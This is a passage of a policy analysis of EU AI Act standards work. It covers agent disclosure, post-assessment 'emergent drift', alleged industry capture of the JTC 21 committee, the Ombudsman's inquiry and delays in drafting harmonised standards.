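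A disclosure standard could specify a notice for every message an agent sends and a machine-readable field naming the company the agent acts for. Testing whether the notice appears would be simple, but working out who should receive one is harder. If the recruitment agent passes a reference check to a second agent, the former manager who answers the questions may not be on anyone's list of affected people. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 standard on impact assessment, offers a way to identify the people a single agent affects, but Nannini and colleagues find that it has no method for following the effects when one agent delegates to others.

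Even a clear notice helps only if the recipient can trust it. Nannini and colleagues cite Shapira and others, who tested deployed agents and found that an adversary could spoof identities. A rejected applicant then could not reliably tell whether the email came from the employer's agent or an impostor.

### Behaviour that changes after assessment

A provider assesses its agent before sale, but the agent may behave differently a year later. The Act addresses this through its rules on "substantial modification", meaning a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and if another company makes the modification,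 that company takes on the provider's duties.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish between ways an agent's behaviour can change. The recruitment agent may choose among tools that the provider has documented, or look up the job description before ranking. This is normal operation if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. The agent may also keep learning, for instance by updating its model from recruiters' decisions, which could be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it.

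Nannini and colleagues use the term "emergent drift" for changes in an agent's behaviour that occur although nobody has altered the software. For example, a hiring agent that remembers, from one vacancy to the next, which candidates each manager liked might over several months come to favour people who resemble earlier hires. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, sets out a test for software changes with three conditions: an update changed the product's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changed or grew, and someone then supplied the modified product. Drift does not fit this test well because it happens gradually, without an update or a new sale to mark the change. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch as the deepest tension in the current rules.

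The logging draft should help, because it has a clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification. It also defines traceability, for Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues would add regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparisons with its behaviour when it was assessed, and thresholds that trigger a new review.

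Those thresholds are difficult to set. The recruitment agent might shortlist 20% of applicants over 50 when the provider assesses it, and 17% of 200 such applicants a month later. The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. With 5,000 applicants the standard error falls to about 0.6 points and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation, but the gap could still come from a change in the vacancies or applicants rather than in the agent. Few employers receive that many applications in a month. The provider could pool results from all its customers, but this might hide drift from one customer's stored memory.

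Researchers have made some progress on measuring drift in systems of several agents. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that introduced an "Agent Stability Index" for such systems and found that their performance can degrade in measurable but uneven ways. But Nannini and colleagues conclude that no validated methods for assessing this drift have yet been published.

### Can an agent that drifts comply?

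In an April 2026 paper, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's essential requirements if its provider cannot trace its drift. They call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". A provider that cannot tell when the agent has left the range of behaviour it assessed also cannot show that the agent is still accurate and robust, or that human oversight and monitoring still work.

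The high-risk requirements did not yet apply in April 2026, so that description of the timing is too strong. Under the July amendment, they will apply to new recruitment agents only from December 2027. The argument is better read as a prediction of what providers will have to prove by then.

It also concerns only drift that the provider cannot trace, and a provider can avoid much of that drift through design. The provider of the recruitment agent could erase the agent's memory after each vacancy, fix its list of tools and keep the same model version until a new one had been tested. The agent would be less useful, since it could no longer learn what a particular manager wanted, but the provider would be assessing a far more stable product.

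The Act allows for systems that adapt. Its definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and a change that the provider planned for is not a substantial modification. A provider might therefore describe a very wide range of behaviour in its first assessment and treat later drift as foreseen. But it would still have to assess the risks across that whole range, and Nannini and colleagues find that the methods for doing so are missing. Their conclusion is persuasive for agents with long-term memory and poor records, but other high-risk agents may still be able to comply.

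A report by The Future Society, which Nannini and colleagues quote, concluded more broadly that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati later said that JTC 21 should prioritise human oversight, the personal data that agents gather continuously, and accuracy in open-ended tasks. The oversight draft that DIN published in August 2026 shows that the committee has not ignored the first of these.

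The doubt looks better founded for data. The dataset draft is confidential, but Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for it, outlined it in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft follows a dataset from planning and raw data through annotation to release, maintenance and use. This structure suits the past applications on which a provider trains a ranking model, but it fits less naturally with what the agent later picks up from emails and calendars, because nobody assembles that information into a dataset and releases it.

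It is too early to judge the accuracy requirements, because DIN opened its project for the separate standard only in August 2026. The recruitment agent shows how hard that standard will be to draft. An employer can see how well the people it hired perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot count how many rejections were mistakes.

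## Capture: who writes the standards

Many of the experts who draft JTC 21's standards work for companies that will have to follow them. The committee needs their knowledge, because few outsiders know how a provider tests a model or records what an agent does. But a company that helps write its own rules has a reason to prefer rules that cost little to follow. Capture occurs when a rule-making process comes to serve the interests of the companies that the rules should constrain.

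### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later writers stress that the stakes are unevenly spread. Suppose a clause on human oversight would cost each vendor of recruitment agents a large sum and spare each job applicant a small risk of wrongful rejection. Each vendor would have good reason to send an engineer to every meeting, but no single applicant would have good reason to attend, even if applicants together would gain more than the vendors lost.

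Stigler wrote about public regulation, where officials are at least formally separate from the industry. On a standards committee, the industry's employees write the text, so their presence alone cannot prove capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic must say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it. A count of committee members shows who had the opportunity to influence the rule, but establishes none of these three points.

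A committee can also favour industry without anyone intending it. If most of its members work in software companies, they will probably find those companies' current practices reasonable, and there may be nobody present to explain how the practices affect a rejected applicant. Disclosure rules help against deliberate steering but do much less about dominance through expertise and attendance, which persists until other groups can afford to take part.

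### How influence works inside a committee

Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the standards, speaking for themselves or their employers. Delegations from the national standards bodies make the strategic decisions, and the national bodies vote on the drafts. Each national body settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members.

A multinational can take part at both levels and in several countries. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in AI standardisation. The interviewees explained that a company with branches in several member states can join the national body in each. One anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised they all had the same line manager.

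Such tactics work because committees decide mostly by consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest sustains its opposition on a substantial point. Somebody, usually the convenor who chairs the working group, has to judge how much an objection matters. Similar comments from seven countries look like broad agreement, while a consumer group that objects alone is easier to treat as an outlier.

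Consultants make it harder to tell whose interests a speaker represents. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to sit on national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. Participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. The investigation did not link any specific consultant to a client, so this remains an allegation, and outsiders cannot check it.

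Whoever supplies the first draft has a further advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said working groups often start with an open call for contributions. A company can then offer its internal policy as the starting text, and the closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Much of JTC 21's material also came from ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled international ones. It could identify the editors of seven of those international standards, and six were corporate representatives.

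Galvagna (2023) interviewed a small number of experts for *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They estimated that a standard takes two to five years to develop, and closer to five in a new field such as AI. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents the trade union confederation ETUC, estimated that participation takes two to ten hours a month for each standard. At that rate, following the nine main AI Act standards would take 18 to 90 hours a month. Some national bodies disregarded consumer groups' contributions because the groups had lost their good standing by missing meetings.

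Corporate experts also find the work heavy. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 published advice in March 2025 on managing the stress of its workload. But a large company can assign salaried staff to standards work, while a union official usually has to fit it around other duties.

Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, told Galvagna that six years of contributions to one standard had changed a single line. Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions for a 60-page standard in one footnote. These examples are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because even industry experts are lucky if one to three of their lines survive the editing, according to David Filip, who convenes an ISO working group on AI trustworthiness.

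Pressure to finish the AI standards may have increased the advantage of regular participants. In October 2025 the board overseeing the technical work of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to ETUC, some experts raised concerns about the board's measures, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan that took those concerns into account. The full working groups could still comment, but only after the small groups had chosen the wording.

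Earlier research suggests that organisation and timing can decide such contests even when nobody breaks the rules. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about international standard-setting and found that companies did better when they learned of proposals early and when their country could present a single position. European firms benefited from national bodies that fed directly into ISO and IEC. American firms, whose domestic system had many competing organisations, often learned of proposals too late.

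JTC 21 complicates that finding, because an American company with offices in Paris, Dublin and Berlin can work within the European system. But Büthe and Mattli mainly explain why some companies prevail over others, and their results provide less evidence about whether companies prevail over the public.

### Deliberate steering: Dual_EC_DRBG

Leaked documents have provided evidence of intent in at least one case, where the interested party was a state agency. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which encryption software makes its keys. ISO and IEC had standardised the method a year earlier. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

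The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. At each step the generator holds a secret number r. It calculates the point rQ and releases most of that point's x-coordinate as its random output. It also calculates rP, which determines its next secret state. An observer cannot feasibly calculate r from the output.

But whoever chose the two points could have picked them so that P = dQ for some secret number d. The generator's output omits only 16 bits of rQ's coordinate, so recovering the full point takes at most 65,536 guesses. Someone who knows d can then multiply rQ by it to get rP, and with it the generator's next state, and predict every later number. The attack is infeasible without d.

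Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. They could show that a secret d might exist, but not that anyone had it. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had built in the weakness and become the standard's sole editor. NIST advised against using the method that month and later withdrew it. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers told it to build enough in-house expertise to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

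The case shows that experts can steer a standard unnoticed, since other participants deferred to the people who knew most. It also shows that intent is hard to prove. Outsiders found the flaw by reading the standard, but evidence of intent came only from a leak. No comparable evidence exists about JTC 21. A weak clause on human oversight would be easier to spot than a secret number, but outsiders couldn't tell who had proposed it or why without the working papers.

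### Two counts of JTC 21

There is no official public breakdown of JTC 21's members by employer. Two unofficial ones point in opposite directions.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people involved in the committee and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 belonged to none of these groups.

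In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures. It added that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than in work on other safety laws. Thirteen months later, the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

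| | LinkedIn count | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 143, out of more than 200 registered experts | Number of answers not published |
| Source of data | Mostly people's own online profiles | Experts' own answers |
| Response rate | Not applicable | Not published |
| Consultants | Separate group, added to industry in the headline figure | Unclear; some may count as "independents" |
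| Main result | 55% corporations and consultancies | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

Neither group is a random sample. The LinkedIn count covers up to about 70% of the registered experts, but it misses people who do not advertise their role, and consultants looking for clients may be especially keen to advertise theirs. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership, although it saw no reason to suspect a bias. The questionnaire might be biased in the opposite direction, because a union representative led the task group that ran it and experts who care about balanced membership may have been more likely to answer. Outsiders cannot check the results, which are on an internal platform open only to participants.

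Much of the disagreement could come from how the consultants are classified. Corporate employees make up 38% of the LinkedIn sample, and adding the consultants produces the corporate majority of 55%. If the consultants were counted as outside industry, 62% of the sample would be too. Both counts could be roughly right about the same committee if many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Settling the matter would require finding out whom the consultants work for.

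Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, about 8% of its sample. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies. These numbers alone do not show that the largest technology companies dominate, but most of the European companies had only one person on the committee, while the American multinationals could send several.

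The national committees provide firmer evidence, because some publish their membership and national bodies hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half the members of the French AI committee, and civil society 4%. Industry also had a majority on the British committee, where two of the 89 members came from civil society. It held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee. These three countries may not be typical. Members are also not equally active. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

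Governments have not always helped other groups to join. For the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 14 member states answered a question about access to national standardisation. Eight had no office or contact person to help small firms, unions, consumer groups or academics take part.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 the campaign group behind the LinkedIn count asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. On 16 July, before it had an answer, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit, so the complaint was about how the Commission supervised them. In August the Commission replied that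 it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The group did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

The complaint relied on *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*, in which the Court of Justice treated cited standards as part of EU law. The group argued that the process for writing them should therefore meet the EU's principles of openness. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, consultants would name their clients, and membership would be balanced.

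Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them, saying she found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

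The European Commission accepted in its reply of 12 February 2026 that it must monitor the process in detail. But it said it held no official statistics on how many members represented industry, consultancies, public authorities or civil society. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission maintains that CEN and CENELEC hold the minutes and that it does not. Yet it told the campaign group in January 2025 that minutes go onto the platform after each meeting, and it told the Ombudsman that five officials from the AI Office unit concerned have access to JTC 21's folders there. It also says that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

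The European Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but not a reason to keep affiliations unpublished, since publishing them would exclude nobody. About publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. That concern has some force for drafts, because the bodies sell the finished texts, but much less for a list of employers.

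The confidentiality rules are narrower than critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Under the European Commission's fuller wording, the ban applies when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and other participants can consent to disclosure. The ban therefore mainly stops people from attributing remarks. Even so, one participant from a non-profit believed that the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee. A separate rule keeps working documents within the participating organisations.

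By spring the European Ombudsman was largely satisfied with the Commission's monitoring, but not with the transparency of the process. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

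The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of non-binding suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The decision clears the Commission's supervision of the process but does not settle whether JTC 21's membership is balanced.

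### Checks on industry's influence

The EU has already changed its voting rules once to limit corporate power. ETSI lets companies vote and gives larger ones more votes. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the national bodies that represent all of a country's interested parties. The EU amended its rules later that year so that only national bodies make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. The Commission also left ETSI out of its request for AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it did so because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI.

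The reform prevents companies from outvoting countries, but they can still influence national votes. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. The head of a delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, but can influence the committee's debate beforehand. Microsoft also co-hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Hosting or sponsoring a meeting gives a company access, but there is no evidence that it changed any clause in the standards.

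Consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups each have an organisation that has the right to take part in standard-setting and receives EU money to do so. According to the European Commission, the average annual grants are €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These grants cover standards in every field, so only part of the money goes to AI.

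Some of these organisations also hold leading posts. Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group with a co-chair from ANEC, which has experts in every working group. But none of these organisations can vote on adopting a standard. Small firms that sell AI may also share some of the larger companies' interests.

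Critics of a standard can also win if the Commission refuses to cite it. Giovannini told Galvagna about a lift standard, written mainly by representatives of five dominant manufacturers, that set the colour contrast of button panels too low for visually impaired people. The Commission declined to cite it because it did not meet accessibility requirements. In another case, Giovannini said, ANEC used evidence from burns hospitals to argue that an international standard allowed household appliances to become dangerously hot. The industry's representatives kept the existing limits, in her view because safer materials would have cost more. This second case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, although the account of the manufacturers' motives comes from the side that lost.

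The closest case in JTC 21 ended differently. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard under the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at ISO and IEC and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management item. Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the Act, the Commission agreed, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. According to ETUC, the working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025. The push for ISO/IEC 42001 may have been a failed attempt at capture, or it may have been ordinary lobbying by companies that already followed the international standard and did not want to adopt a second one.

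This check works best when the law gives the Commission something to compare the standard with. Officials could see that the lift panels were not accessible and that ISO used a different concept of risk. JTC 21's risk management draft lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable, which suits companies, and officials have less to compare it with.

Yet industry may not have had to fight for this result. JTC 21 experts told Galvagna in 2023 that they avoided setting levels of acceptable risk or accuracy because they thought lawmakers should do so. Union representatives held similar views. James Davenport, a British delegate, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No EU or British law specified whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or reflect the mix of applicants, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to decide.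 More civil society experts would help a committee notice who might be harmed, but by this reasoning their presence would not give it the authority to make such decisions.

The European consumer organisation BEUC therefore calls, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), for product laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. It also wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of impact assessments, to check that legislative proposals do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Elected lawmakers would then have to settle questions like Davenport's or openly leave them to the courts.

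According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), the Commission's proposal of October 2026 would replace the 2012 regulation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to widen participation for smaller firms. SMEunited, which represents such firms, warned that the proposal could instead reduce their role to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). More places for small firms would make the industry side more varied, but would not in themselves bring in anyone to speak for job applicants.

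## Delay: standards that arrive after the technology

Every group that joins a standards committee brings comments that the drafters have to answer, so wider participation usually slows drafting. The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports that harmonised European standards already take six years on average to produce, and describes this as much too slow for lawmakers, markets and global competition.

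### What the six years include

The count starts when the Commission begins preparing a request and ends when it cites the standard. The Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, breaks the average down by stage. The table adds the dates of EN 18286, the quality management standard.

| Stage | Before 2013 (estimates) | 2024 evaluation | EN 18286 |
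|---|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts the request | 0.8 to 1 year | 1.7 years | Not counted |
| Standards bodies accept it | 0.4 years | 0.1 years | Included in the next row |
| Drafting, enquiry and voting | 2.9 to 5 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Standards bodies submit the finished text | 5.4 years | 0.3 years | Included in the next row |
| Commission assesses and cites it | No figure | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |
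| Total | 9.5 to 11.8 years | 6.1 years | 3.4 years from the first request |

The total time has fallen by at least a third since the 2012 regulation took effect, mostly because the standards bodies now take about three months to submit finished standards for citation, down from more than five years. Drafting still takes at least as long as the lower of the two earlier estimates, and the Commission now spends longer preparing its requests.

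The official figures combine drafting and voting, but the dates for EN 18286 show them separately. JTC 21 needed 29 months from the first request to get a draft to public enquiry. Comments and votes took another eight and a half months, and the Commission's assessment took three. The average standard takes 4.4 years from request to citation, so EN 18286 was a year faster. Writing and agreeing the text took as long as usual, but the standards bodies and the Commission saved a year by handling it quickly after adoption.

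The two sides disagree about who causes the delay. A European Parliament committee heard in March 2026 that a standard takes eight years on average. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) responded with the Commission's own figure of 6.1 years. In CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, the standards bodies attribute about half of that time to themselves and much of the rest to the Commission's checks. Their evidence is that a European standard with no legal role takes 2.6 years to draft, while a harmonised one takes 3.1. The gap is wider for standards based on ISO or IEC texts, at 2.7 years against 4.4.

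The checks may not explain the whole gap, since standards that support a law may also cover more disputed subjects. But reforming the Commission's part in the process could do little to help standards keep up with a fast-moving technology. Without any request, legal review or citation, CEN and CENELEC would still need more than two and a half years to write an ordinary standard.

### Why the AI standards missed their deadlines

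The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament. That allowed 23 months for work that takes 37 on average, and lawmakers were still changing the bill at the time. JTC 21 missed that deadline, then missed the August 2025 deadline set by the revised request of June 2025.

A 2025 presentation on the Council of the EU's website projected that the first standards would be ready in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply that August, so providers would at best have received the standards shortly before they had to comply.

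The presentation attributed the delay partly to the technical complexity of the work and partly to the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no established practice. A committee for lifts can write down what good manufacturers already do, but nobody had a tested method for deciding whether a recruiter's review of an agent's rejections was effective. JTC 21 therefore had to do some of the research as well as the drafting.

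The committee also had other work. Portail Qualité counts 35 JTC 21 standards and related documents under development, and the missing AI Act standards are a minority of them. On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request. According to ETUC, the pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working group responsible has dealt with the comments. The pause was a sensible way to free up experts, but it also temporarily blocked any separate standard for agents that the request did not call for.

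### The October 2025 measures

Two weeks later the board added a small drafting group for the most delayed texts and the option of skipping the formal vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* called the package exceptional and temporary, and set a target of having the standards available by the end of 2026.

Normally the committee works through the enquiry comments and puts a revised text to the vote. If it skips the vote, it leaves the comments for the next edition. This saves more than the voting time, which CEN has cut to four weeks, according to its *Improving the EN Development Process*. If a consumer group pointed out in the enquiry that a clause on human oversight could not work, the committee could publish the clause anyway and start fixing it afterwards.

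The leaders of several of the AI standards projects objected within days, asking CEN and CENELEC on 23 October to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, describes warnings from committee members that the changes could have serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which agreement was hardest to reach.

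The critics have a good case about the comments but a weaker one about consensus, because the working groups still saw each draft before the enquiry and the national bodies could still vote it down. The national bodies did vote down EN 18286 at the first attempt, so it could not go straight to publication despite the shortcut.

The measures have not met their target either. The logging draft was due to go to enquiry on 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, but did not go until 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. The drafts might have been even later without the measures, but nobody can tell by how much.

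### What is still missing in December 2026

Eight of the nine main standards for high-risk systems are missing, and the drafts on data quality, transparency and accuracy have not reached the enquiry stage.

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the other standards will take. At that pace, a standard has to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the rules for recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses start to apply. The German standards body dates the transparency draft to January 2027, and it opened its project on accuracy only in August 2026. Both standards will probably arrive after the rules start to apply unless the shortcut works better for them than it did for EN 18286.

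The gaps matter most to providers of biometric systems, who need the whole set of standards to assess their own compliance. A late standard on accuracy alone could require them to use a notified body. Even standards that arrive on time may leave providers only a few months to redesign their products to meet them.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. If the Commission requested them in January 2027 and the work took the average time, the first would be cited in mid-2031.

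### How the delay moved the law

Industry asked for more time well before the high-risk rules were due. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German digital association Bitkom called for a 24-month extension and for fewer standards, limited to what the Act makes mandatory. ETUC reported that in late 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates.

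The European Parliament and the Council kept those dates but dropped the link. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. Parliament and the Council cited the late standards as one reason for the delay. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were originally due to apply.

Fixed dates remove an incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, the date an act of Parliament took effect would have depended partly on a private committee's pace, and the companies whose staff sit on that committee would have had a reason to let it work slowly. There is no published evidence that anyone slowed the drafting on purpose, and the known causes are enough to explain the delay. If the accuracy standard is not ready in December 2027, providers must now comply without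 it, unless lawmakers postpone the rules again.

The postponement also gives companies longer to qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market, so more agents may never have to meet the high-risk rules. According to the regulation's preamble, once one unit has been lawfully marketed, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company can therefore place an agent on the market in November 2027 and keep selling the same design under the exemption after the rules apply, while a competitor that launches a month later has to meet all of them.

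*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes to the Act are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a new date does not change that. The postponement did help with the standards, because without it the high-risk rules would have applied last August with no cited standard.

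### Construction, medical devices and cybersecurity

The AI standards are not unusually late by European norms. Delays were worse in construction. After the *James Elliott* ruling of 2016, the Commission began checking standards more strictly and almost stopped citing construction standards. When it proposed a new construction products law in 2022, it said that hardly any of the standards it had received in recent years could be cited, mainly because of legal defects. More than 400 construction standards already had legal effect, and many stayed in force in old versions while their replacements were delayed.

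The cement industry shows the harm that delay can do. Smith reports that the revision of EN 197-1, the main cement standard, has been under way for over a decade and has pushed the industry towards other routes. In 2021 CEN put newer blends that need less clinker, the ingredient behind most of cement's carbon emissions, into a separate standard, EN 197-5, which has no harmonised status. In construction, a manufacturer whose product falls under a harmonised standard must use that standard to get the CE mark, so an outdated one can hold back a better product. The AI Act lets providers depart from a standard, so a similar backlog should do less damage.

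Medical device manufacturers managed for a while without cited standards. The EU adopted its current regulation in April 2017 and began applying it on 26 May 2021. The first citations came seven weeks later, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182, and covered only five standards, mostly on sterilisation. Manufacturers used the latest international standards as evidence of the state of the art, although these gave them no presumption of conformity. This was possible because the field had decades of such standards to draw on. Makers of AI agents have far fewer, and the Commission has already found the main one, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable.

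The first standard came faster under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products and software. The European Commission requested the standards in February 2025, and the first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 21 months, compared with almost 38 from request to adoption for EN 18286. The drafters had a finished law to work from and a more mature field to draw on.

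But this first standard sets out general principles for managing security over a product's life. More than 30 others are still in preparation, including those with detailed requirements for products such as routers, browsers and smart locks. The AI Act's first standard was also general, covering how a company organises its work. In both cases, manufacturers are still waiting for the standards that specify what to build.

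### What changed in 41 months

EN 18286 took about 41 months from the first request to citation. The Commission made that request in May 2023, 18 months before the AI company Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. Three dated versions of MCP had appeared by the time the enquiry on EN 18286 opened at the end of October 2025, and a fourth followed within a month. The second version added rules on how software proves that it may use a tool, so a security standard built around the first would have been out of date in under five months.

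The models changed as well. In May 2023, OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-4, and Anthropic was selling its first generation of Claude. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so the two companies had introduced four new generations before the public could comment on the standard. Both have since released newer models.

Version numbers are a crude measure because companies choose them partly for marketing, so the change in how agents were used is a better one. In the spring of 2023, agents were mostly hobbyist experiments that often got stuck repeating the same step. By the time the Commission cited EN 18286, companies were deploying them at scale. The request could not have included a standard on connecting agents to tools, since hardly anyone was doing that when it was written.

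### Do process standards age more slowly?

Defenders of the European method can reply that a well-written standard does not need to keep up with each product. For example, a company can apply EN 18286's requirements on testing and change management as easily to an agent that uses MCP as to a credit-scoring model from 2023, and it can handle a new version of the protocol like any other change.

A standard's age alone is also a poor sign that it is obsolete. The European Commission found that most of the harmonised standards now cited are more than five years old, but many of them may still be adequate. For example, the cylinder used to test for small toy parts still works because the size of children's throats has not changed.

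The reply is convincing for quality management, but EN 18286 ages slowly because it leaves the technical choices to the provider. A requirement to test an agent against attacks will still make sense in 2035, but it does not specify which attacks to try or how many the agent may fail to resist. A standard that specified these would protect job applicants better and would need revising much sooner.

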